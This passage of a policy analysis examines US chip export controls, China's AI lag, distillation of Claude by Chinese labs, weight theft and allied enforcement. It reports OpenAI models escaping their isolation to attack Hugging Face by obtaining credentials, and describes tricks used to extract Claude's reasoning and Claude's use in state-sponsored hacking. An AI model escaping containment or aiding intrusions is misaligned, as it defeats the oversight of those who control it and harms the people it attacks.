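AI could instead speed up these efficiency gains. METR's investigation of Anthropic found that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. METR was confident, though, that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

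Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that capability depends on both training compute and methods. If compute grows at its old pace and capability improves twice as fast, methods must be improving 2 to 3 times as fast. Methods in turn depend on both research labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to grow by the square of the speedup in methods, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because easy ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at 12.

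How long a ceiling on China's AI capability would last depends mainly on how fast methods improve. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year, China would close a hundredfold gap in computing power in 4.2 years. If methods improved 2.5 to 3 times as fast as that, it would take 1.4 to 1.7 years.

Data from OpenAI also suggest that algorithmic progress has sped up. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a line to these data that falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Loss also falls when a company trains larger models, so this isn't a direct measure of algorithmic progress. But Kaplan showed that Anthropic's loss has fallen too, and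 McCandlish said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, as 机器之心 reports. Larger training runs are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

China would not automatically get the same acceleration, because it would need models that are good enough at research and chips to run them. With a tenth of the chips, fully automated research would run at a tenth of the speed. Doubling the rate of progress would turn a factor of 6 a year into 36, but at a tenth of that doubled rate the factor would be only 1.4, and a ceiling with *R* = 10 would last six or seven years. This is the best argument for expecting controls to constrain China more in the future than they have so far. However, China also has a great many human researchers, who can have ideas without chips.

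The acceleration also makes the timing of a halt important. Methods that American companies discover in the last months before a halt reduce the computing power that anyone who learns them needs to reach dangerous capability. At the faster rates, delaying a halt by a year could close most of the gap it relies on.

### How far Chinese models trail

Published measures of the Chinese lag disagree, partly because some are in test points and others are in months. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 had just reached the top of a global ranking for coding by AI agents. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3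 percent in October. A gap in test scores can shrink simply because both countries' models are nearing the maximum score, so these percentages are a poor guide to how far behind China is.

Measuring the gap in time is more useful when considering a halt. Ho and colleagues found that frontier models gained about 0.55 units a year on their combined scale, so a gap of 0.2 units equals a little over four months. Parrack puts the American research lead in October 2026 at a few months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. The narrowing in the summer and the later warning could both be right, since the newest American models came out in between. Comparisons of public models understate the gap if American companies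 are holding back better models than their Chinese rivals are.

A lag of this size is roughly what we would expect from the difference in compute. Parrack estimates that a leading Chinese lab has about 3.5 times less compute than an American one. If the two use equally good methods and *a* × *h* is 6, the Chinese lab needs a little over eight months to reach the American lab's current level. If the true lag is closer to four months, Chinese developers are doing slightly better than that, possibly by devoting more of their compute to a single model, distilling American models, or using better methods.

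Chinese companies want more compute than they have. They have rushed to rent Nvidia chips abroad, and DeepSeek has returned to Nvidia. They would have little reason to do this if better methods had made up for the shortage.

### Whether scarcity has made Chinese labs more efficient

Some evidence supports the popular view that the controls backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to do more with less computing power. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's weakened H800s, and R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 within months. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted toward topics such as compressing models and running them more efficiently. Chinese developers also turned to open models around major American policy changes. Weekly copies of each Chinese language-model project on the software site GitHub rose by an average of 0.143, compared with 0.012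 for American projects.

These are correlations, and Chinese researchers might have moved toward the same subjects anyway as language models became popular. Most of the subjects also concern running or adapting a model, and progress there does little to reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous one from scratch. Ordinary efficiency gains could explain DeepSeek's success too. Epoch AI points out that if the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, a competent follower should be able to match a leading model within months using less compute, especially with some distillation.

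Bloomberg Intelligence thinks the leaner Chinese approach may give up some performance. Anthropic argues that a shortage of computing power leads to fewer discoveries. It campaigns for the controls, but its own training runs support the argument. Anthropic has far more compute than any Chinese lab, yet many of its 2026 models took much less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, according to 机器之心. If scarcity were the main source of efficiency, a company with so many chips should not be among the leaders in efficiency.

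The shortage of computing power has probably pushed Chinese researchers toward efficiency while reducing the total amount of research they do. The net effect so far has been small enough that China is still only months behind. If Chinese methods had improved much more slowly than American ones since 2022, the lag should have grown to years by now. We can infer less from this about a halt if Chinese labs kept up largely by copying American models, because they would have no newer ones to copy once American companies stopped.

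## Copying, stealing and downloading models

China could get a dangerous model without the chips to train one from scratch. Its developers could train a model on a stronger model's answers, steal a finished model's weights, or download published weights. Chip controls don't directly block any of these, though each still takes some compute.

### How distillation works

Distillation originally meant training a "student" model to match the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" model gives to each possible next word. Competitors usually see only the teacher's text, so people now use the term for a simpler method. A lab collects a stronger model's outputs and trains its own model to predict them, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains.

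The most useful outputs include the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, because they show the student model how to solve a problem. Anthropic tries to stop others from collecting this reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a lab that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning. Most of the tricks failed, but the lab used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. Another lab asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages.

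A teacher model can also grade a student model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a set of criteria, then used the scores as feedback in training. This takes more compute than copying the teacher's answers, because the student's developer has to run the student on its own chips to attempt each problem.

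Training on copied answers takes little compute. Suppose a lab collects 150 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each, or 1.5 trillion tokens, and trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on them once. At six operations per parameter per token, this takes 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which Huawei's data center at Horinger could complete in under eight hours. But the model first needs ordinary pretraining, which on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about 13 times as much.

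Distillation mainly saves a lab from repeating the experiments and post-training that gave the teacher model its skills, but it doesn't remove the need for a large training run. Anthropic argues that chip controls also limit distillation, because doing it at scale takes advanced chips. Pretraining does take them, as does any grading that requires many attempts. But American chips generate the teacher's answers, and a lab that already has a good base model needs few chips of its own to train on those answers.

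### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Chinese customers use "transfer stations", intermediaries that pass requests to American models and hide where they come from. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes the industry behind them. Some suppliers register accounts in bulk, others provide foreign phone numbers, and agents travel to poor countries to recruit people to pass identity checks in person. Customers pay as much as 70 to 90 percent less than the official price, partly because transfer stations sell records of their conversations to Chinese model developers.

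Anthropic has published these counts:

| Company | When Anthropic disclosed it | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Alibaba (April 22 to June 5) | June 2026 | 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering |
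| Alibaba (May to July) | September 2026 | 151 million | Written reasoning, long tasks |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their figures shouldn't be added. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba moved to another. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

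China disputes the accusations. Its commerce ministry said American officials' claims of industrial-scale distillation had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes a Chinese expert who called them an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation. That is true, but Anthropic's complaint is about fraudulent accounts and copying without permission.

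Alibaba also used Claude in its AI research, to help build training environments and internal infrastructure and design new models. Such access lets a Chinese lab use American chips for automated research, which partly offsets the chip shortage that would otherwise slow that research in China.

### How much capability came from copying

The 2026 joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, calls distillation the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' AI development. It says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5, and that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the true cost of the data it extracted.

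The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core, but these show how much effort the companies put in, not how much they gained. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, yet R1 came out in early 2025, before either of them. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that the effect of distillation has been oversold, because a frontier model's outputs give a student model a very good start in reasoning but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to those outputs would be a temporary setback. Independent labs would suffer most, while companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data.

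Anthropic found in its own tests that distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had harvested. The amount of data can be small. If each exchange ran to 10,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would come to 1.5 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what a large model trains on. Anthropic also found that the gains spread across subjects, so a student model can come closer to dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. The student does not inherit the teacher's safeguards.

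The narrow benchmark gap between American and Chinese models also doesn't show how much of China's progress came from distillation and how much from Chinese engineering, as SCSP cautions in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think tank report critical of the distillation campaigns. The report puts the American model Fable 5 at 163 on Epoch AI's capability index and the Chinese model Kimi K3 at 158. The American frontier stood at about 142 in January 2025, so at its average pace since then, five points is roughly four months of progress.

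If Chinese labs trail by four months, and their shortage of compute would predict a lag of about eight, then distillation shortens their lag by roughly four months at most.

A better test would be a period in which Chinese labs kept their chips but lost access to every American model, which hasn't happened yet.

### Stealing the weights

A country that steals a model doesn't need the compute that went into training it. If an American company uses 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to train a model and China steals it, China gets a model that would take 100 days to train on 290,000 H100s. China could then run it on a couple of servers, or train it further to remove its safeguards. A single theft could therefore defeat a limit on training that had worked perfectly until then.

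Model weights are large files but not hard to move. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. A thief who sent them out at 10 megabits a second, about the rate of one or two high-definition video streams, would need 13 days. A company can watch for such transfers and restrict what leaves the machines that hold the weights, but Barnett cites research on compressing weights so heavily that theft becomes easier.

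Developers also have many copies to protect. Barnett notes that ordinary training spreads copies of a model across many chips and saves intermediate versions. An attacker with access to the hardware might even recover weights from physical signals such as power use.

Outsiders know little about how well the labs protect all this, because companies have good reasons to keep their defenses secret and a successful theft might never become public. One discouraging example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by models that OpenAI believed it had isolated. The models obtained credentials and found an unknown vulnerability. Woodward and Rogoyski treat this as a failure by the people in charge to contain them. A model's escape is a different problem from hackers getting in, but OpenAI had still misjudged how well it had sealed off some of its most capable models.

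Attackers are improving too. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, and got into a few of them. The model did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. A year later, GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a hardened test network that no one was defending in about five hours. AI companies can use the same models to find and fix their own weaknesses, so it is unclear which side gains more.

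The distillation campaigns are mild evidence that China's companies did not have Claude's weights. Alibaba probably would not have run 151 million exchanges through fraudulent accounts if it could have run the model itself. A Chinese intelligence service could still have stolen weights and kept them to itself.

Keeping a model private prevents copying by distillation but makes theft more attractive, because theft becomes the main way to get the model. A lab can't distill a model it can't query, and Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not open to the public. If American companies stopped with models like Anthropic's three unreleased ones on their servers, the most dangerous weights in the world might be ones that no outsider had tested.

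### Models anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without paying to train it. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers adopted American open models extensively, and the security agencies list a small open-weight OpenAI model among those that Moonshot distilled. Some Americans want more models published this way. Nvidia and other companies argue that American leadership depends partly on widely used open models, and the Department of Energy has started an initiative to support open models for science.

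Western open models now give China little that it lacks, because the strongest open models are Chinese. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it promised to publish the full weights within two weeks. British and American government testers compared its hacking skills with those of leading closed models whose safeguards they had switched off. Woodward and Rogoyski report these results:

- On 41 tasks that required exploiting recent flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so on about 20.
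- On a simulated company network with weak defenses, Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times.
- Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

The best open model was still well behind at hacking, even though its overall score was close to Fable 5's. This fits the view that distillation passes on some skills better than others, though the testers did not examine what caused the gap.

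Developers also keep improving models after downloading them. Jin and colleagues compared official releases with versions that other developers had trained further. In every size class, the best of these versions repeatedly matched or beat the original. The advantage shrank as models got larger, so outside developers probably improve frontier models less.

It is uncertain whether Chinese companies will keep publishing their best work. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that they seemed to be moving away from open release. Two months later Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and President Xi Jinping called for open-source development. If Chinese companies keep publishing their best work, a dangerous model built in China would soon be available everywhere, and limits on China's chips would no longer contain it.

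### The order of June 2026

The United States has tried once to control models directly. An order of June 12, 2026, required a license before any foreigner could use Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Graylin and Rosenwasser report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security cited a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting past the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, so businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

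The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and advertised it as a model that no border could cut off. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this the market's reply. But Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, so the release shows that an alternative already existed, not that the order created one.

They also object that the order shut out many of the people who build American models, since up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading labs were born abroad. Some of them are now citizens, so the share affected would be smaller, but a lab could not easily do without those who aren't.

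On June 30 Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls. They had lasted 18 days.

The episode shows that a government can act much faster against a model that runs on a company's servers than against chips. Officials cut off access to Fable 5 within hours, while they have no way to switch off an H100 in Shanghai. But the order worked because it cut off every user. Uren thinks it probably would have prevented Chinese distillation for that reason alone, and expects the gray market to adjust to anything short of an outright ban. A narrower rule would depend on distinguishing Chinese labs from ordinary customers, which transfer stations are built to prevent.

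The security agencies recommend milder measures. They want companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, share what they learn with competitors, and subtly change their answers to suspected distillers so that the copies are less useful. These steps should make distillation slower and more expensive, but Chinese labs will still have the answers they have already collected.

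### Copying during a halt

In a race, Chinese labs get a stronger model to copy every few months, and a halt would end that supply. They could still catch up with the last American models they can access, but a model trained only on another model's answers doesn't usually surpass it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models, came from companies with a lot of compute. If those companies stopped, Chinese labs would have to make the next discoveries themselves, with fewer chips for experiments.

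This strengthens the case that controls could work without China's consent. The size of the effect depends on how much China gains from distillation, which is disputed. If the security agencies are right that copying is the core of Chinese AI development, China's progress should slow sharply once frontier models stop improving. If copying saves China only a few months, its progress would barely slow.

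Chinese labs can also keep training models without using an American model as a teacher. In programming and mathematics, a computer can often check whether an answer is right, so a model can learn from its own attempts. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, notes that open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, so labs don't need access to Claude or GPT.

Barnett's plan would let people keep using existing models during a halt, which makes the halt much easier for the public to accept. Chinese labs could then still reach those models through transfer stations, train their own models on the outputs, and use the existing models for research. The government could withdraw the strongest models, as it did for 18 days in June, but it would then have to justify the loss to its own businesses and allies for years.

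Theft becomes more worthwhile during a halt. Stolen weights normally lose their value within months, as better models appear. If no better models are being built, the best American model remains the best for as long as the halt lasts, and Chinese hackers have all that time to steal it.

American companies could reduce this risk by deleting any model above the permitted level, but they would have to be certain that nobody had already taken a copy. That is almost as difficult as proving the deletion to a rival, which nobody knows how to do. A halt without China would not require such proof. Companies would also resist destroying models worth billions of dollars, and the military might want to keep them in case China passed the permitted level.

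The US government could forbid American companies from releasing new open-weight models, but Chinese developers would keep every model they had already downloaded, along with their own. They would start the halt with Kimi K3 or something better, and could spend the first years of the halt improving it.

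## Whether the United States and its allies would keep the controls in place

In a halt, chip controls would mainly be used to stop China from training a dangerous model from scratch, and they can do that only while governments enforce them. A ten-year halt would run through at least two American presidential elections and probably several changes of government in the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The chip controls are four years old, and Washington has already loosened them more than once.

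Even a short lapse matters, because chips sold during it keep working afterwards. If the chance of a serious lapse were 10 percent each year, the chance of going ten years without one would be 35 percent. At 20 percent a year, it would be 11 percent. Nobody can measure the real yearly chance, but the record since 2025 gives little reason to think these assumed rates are too high.

### Reversals in Washington

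In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to keep selling China the H20, a chip weakened for the Chinese market. In June, members of Congress asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent whether the administration might ease chip controls in its trade talks with Beijing, and he cited the new H20 restriction as proof that it was tightening them. By mid-July the administration had dropped the restriction. Bessent now called it "all part of a mosaic" in which each side had things the other wanted, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025).

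In August the Bureau of Industry and Security approved sales of the H20 and a similar AMD chip, on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Constitution forbids export taxes and that a separate law forbids the bureau from charging for licenses. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, objected in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that such controls "should not be up for negotiation". The reversal led to few sales because Chinese officials raised security concerns about the H20. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

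The AI Diffusion Rule never took practical effect. It would have let 18 close partners buy chips freely and would have capped how much compute each company could send to most other countries. The Trump administration abandoned it two days before most of its requirements were due to start on May 15, 2025. Nothing replaced its limits on cloud access until November 2026, when the Commerce Department formally repealed most of the rule and issued a much narrower one.

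### The H200

In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip more than six times as fast as the H20 for training. The U.S. government would take a 25 percent cut. Trump said he had told President Xi Jinping and that Xi had responded favorably, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule set several conditions besides its cap on volume. A seller must certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders or take foundry capacity from them. An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips in the United States, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. The testing requirement also helps explain how the government could collect its 25 percent, because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and they have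 to enter the United States to reach the laboratory. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that Trump imposed a 25 percent import duty on similar chips at the same time. The duty looks like a way to tax the sales without taxing an export.

The bureau granted licenses generously. In November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, and the bureau had approved more than 879,000. The approvals came within about six months, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Four companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, including Tencent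 and Alibaba, accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 percent. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times investigation that found some buyers had ties to blacklisted companies and to suppliers of China's military.

Very few of the chips arrived. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August, ByteDance and Tencent were each reported to have received about 10,000 (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*). A few other companies later received similar batches. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

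The table treats every chip as equal to one H100 and shows the largest training run that each number of chips could complete in 100 days at 40 percent of peak speed.

| Stage | Chips | Training run in 100 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers requested | 3.4 million | 1.2 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
| Washington approved by May 2026 | 879,000 | 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Beijing might allow, at most | 200,000 | 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
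| ByteDance and Tencent received by August | 20,000 | 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The approved chips would have increased China's stock of about 2 million H100-equivalents by more than 40 percent, but Beijing seems to have prevented most of that increase. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that Chinese officials required companies to state how many H200s they wanted and why, and that the total allowed might be below 200,000. The officials also wanted the chips kept outside the mainland so that Huawei and other Chinese designers would not lose customers. The American rule, however, kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers in other countries. Hong Kong met both governments' conditions because American export rules treat it as part of China, but it has its own customs border.

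The small number of deliveries is poor evidence that American controls held. Beijing turned chips away because it expected Chinese suppliers to improve and Nvidia to remain available if they didn't. If it expected a permanent cutoff, it would probably tell its companies to buy everything they could.

### The case for selling

In a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, Kessler defended the H200 decision by saying that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang has long made a similar argument, and Fortune (2025) reported his complaint that the controls encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market. If Chinese engineers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei gets less help in improving its own, and Washington keeps some influence over what China uses. Sales also bring in money for research and,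 under Trump's terms, for the Treasury. Another argument is that refusing to sell a chip achieves nothing if Huawei already offers one as good.

Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* replies that China does not intend to stay dependent on American technology, whatever Washington sells it. That seems to describe Chinese policy accurately, though companies may move more slowly than their government wants. DeepSeek, for example, went back to Nvidia. The comparison with Huawei's chips is a stronger argument for selling the H20 than for selling the H200, which is about twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Huawei already sells all the chips it can make, so for now an imported H200 mostly adds to China's compute instead of replacing an Ascend.

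Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025) describes a letter in which former officials raised two other objections to selling the H20 to China. They argued that chips for China use scarce manufacturing capacity that could supply American developers. They also argued that the decision to resume sales would confuse allies, who might hesitate the next time Washington asked them to give up their own sales.

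The revenue argument is currently weak. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its most recent quarter, about 2 percent of the $108 billion it had forecast for the whole company. Nvidia left Chinese data center chips out of that forecast. It can do without China because it can sell nearly everything it makes to other customers.

The software argument has some merit in the case of a halt. If China relied on Nvidia until the halt began, it would have weaker chips of its own to fall back on, but it would also own every Nvidia chip it had bought. Rhodium Group describes the new approach as a sliding scale, whereas the earlier policy froze China's access in place. On a sliding scale, China may buy better chips as American ones improve.

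### A ban written into law

Most of these changes needed no vote in Congress, because the Export Control Reform Act leaves the details to the executive. The AI Overwatch Act, which Republican Jim Banks sponsored in the Senate, would limit that freedom. It would ban sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.

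On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) describes this as the first time he had signaled support for the chip measures. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed. The agreement also includes the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, and McGuire expects all three measures to pass by the end of the year. As of December 7, the Senate had not voted, and Banks was still urging it to act.

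But a year earlier, with White House support, Nvidia got Congress to drop a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the 2025 defense bill. Banks says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. Since then, the Megaspeed affair has made it politically damaging to defend chip sales to China. Democrats will control both houses from January, and Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) shows them pressing Trump on the issue in September. Public opinion also favors controls. Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) cites a national survey in which 57 percent supported strict limits on selling China the most advanced AI chips and 36 percent opposed them.

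A law is harder to reverse than a rule, since repeal needs another act of Congress. But the ban would last 18 months, which is short compared with a halt. If it began in December 2026, it could expire in mid-2028, during a presidential campaign. The ban also leaves out the H200, which is good enough to train models like those of 2026. The 30-day window resembles the one Congress has for foreign arms sales, where the president can veto a resolution of disapproval and no such resolution has ever stopped a sale. The White House has not become hostile to Nvidia, either. Lau and colleagues report that Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the company's board to bring Huang back.

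### What the allies supply and what they risk

The Netherlands matters most for processors because of ASML's lithography machines. Successive Dutch governments have refused to allow exports of EUV machines to China since 2019, the longest unbroken commitment in the system of controls. They have been more reluctant to restrict DUV machines, which also print chips for cars and washing machines. Dutch officials began requiring export licenses for the newer immersion DUV models in 2023 and added two older ones in 2024. The second step partly served to take decisions about Dutch exports back from Washington, which had already claimed the right to restrict those two models.

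The current dispute is over servicing. ASML has contracts with customers in China for parts and repairs, and a ban would mean abandoning machines that it sold lawfully. In response, American negotiators softened the MATCH Act so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines, which earlier versions would have banned outright. But the Dutch objection was partly about who decides, and requiring a license from Washington does not resolve that. ASML's financial interest has shrunk, however. China provided over a third of its revenue in 2024, and the company expects about 20 percent in 2026.

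Japan supplies the widest range of goods. Tokyo Electron makes machines that coat, etch and clean wafers. Nikon is the only company besides ASML that makes immersion lithography machines, so a Dutch ban without a Japanese one would leave China another supplier. Japanese companies also produce roughly nine-tenths of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography requires. Photoresist is hard to stockpile because it spoils within months. Japan has required licenses to export 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. But at times in 2024, Tokyo Electron earned more than 40 percent of its revenue in China.

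South Korea controls the supply of HBM, the part Huawei needs most urgently. If Korean HBM became freely available, Huawei's output could more than double without any new lithography machines, because SMIC can already make far more processors than Huawei has memory for. The American rule of December 2024 covers Korean HBM through the foreign direct product rule, so South Korea did not have to impose its own ban. This spares it a quarrel with China, but makes the restriction dependent on the United States keeping the rule in place.

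Samsung and SK Hynix each have large memory factories in China, which gives both Washington and Beijing leverage over them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States withdrew the factories' standing permission to import American equipment, effective at the end of 2025. Washington then gave the companies licenses for 2026, so they now need its approval every year. Beijing could hamper the factories if Seoul tightened its export controls.

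Taiwan is the least able to break with the United States on the controls. It relies on American weapons and diplomatic support, and in 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted customers. TSMC made dies for Huawei by mistake, which suggests that poor checking is a bigger risk there than a change of policy.

### Rare earths and other retaliation

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in small quantities for magnets, lasers and many electronic parts. They are not especially scarce, but separating them is difficult and polluting. China mines about 70 percent of the world's supply, refines about 90 percent and makes a similar share of the strongest magnets. A car has dozens of small motors that need these magnets, and a missing part worth a few dollars can stop an assembly line.

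In 2023 China began to require licenses for exports of gallium and germanium, which go into specialized chips and infrared equipment. In December 2024 it banned shipments of both to the United States, one day after Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began to require licenses for exports of seven rare earths and magnets that contain them. Within weeks, shortages had stopped some car production in the United States and Europe.

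The United States replied in May by restricting exports of chip-design software, most of which comes from American companies. In July it withdrew that restriction in return for China's promise to resume licensing magnet exports. This is the clearest example of China getting a control removed by retaliating. The Congressional Research Service says the bureau also reportedly held back other actions against China during the tariff talks.

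China announced further export controls in October 2025, requiring a license even for some foreign-made goods that contained tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. The rules resembled America's foreign direct product rule. Trump threatened tariffs of 100 percent, and three weeks later the two governments agreed to a truce. China suspended the new rules for a year, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, which had extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies.

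China has won significant but limited concessions through retaliation so far. It recovered its access to design software and kept the Affiliates Rule from taking effect. The H20 and H200 decisions came during the same negotiations, and Bessent's remark suggests a connection, but Nvidia's lobbying could also explain them. China did not get EUV machines, Blackwell chips or relief from the HBM controls, though it reportedly asked for that relief.

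China can hurt American allies more easily than it can hurt the United States. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packages simple chips for most of the world's large carmakers. Some manufacturers cut production, and the Dutch government suspended its takeover order in November. Japan had a similar experience in 2010, when Chinese rare earth shipments stopped during a dispute over islands. Japan spent more than a decade finding other suppliers and reduced its dependence on Chinese rare earths from about 90 percent to about 60 percent.

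China also uses regulation. The Congressional Research Service reports that a 2020 antitrust settlement obliges Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its chips. In 2025, a Chinese regulator accused Nvidia of breaking the settlement.

All of these measures cost China sales and give its customers a reason to find other suppliers. Western governments are now paying for mines and magnet factories, so the threat should weaken during the 2030s. A halt that began soon would have to withstand the threat until then, and it would give China a much stronger motive to retaliate than a tariff dispute would. The United States and its allies could reduce this risk by stockpiling refined rare earths and magnets before announcing the halt.

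### The Cold War committee

The closest precedent for allied controls is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. The United States and its European allies founded it in 1949 to keep military and advanced civilian technology from communist countries. Japan joined soon afterwards, and CoCom eventually had 17 members. CoCom was not based on a treaty, so members agreed on lists of controlled goods and enforced them through their own laws. A member that wanted to sell a listed good as an exception needed the consent of all the others.

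CoCom lasted 44 years, longer than most proposed halts would last. The Soviet Union still got computers, because its engineers copied IBM's mainframes and smugglers brought in machines the engineers could not copy, but Soviet computing stayed years behind.

Members of CoCom, the Cold War export control group, had disputes similar to the later ones over ASML's sales to China. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honor the contracts, and Reagan withdrew the ban within five months. Enforcement could also fail badly. In the early 1980s a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba and a Norwegian state company secretly supplied the Soviet Union with milling machines and controllers, which its navy used to make quieter submarine propellers.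 The public did not learn of the sales until 1987.

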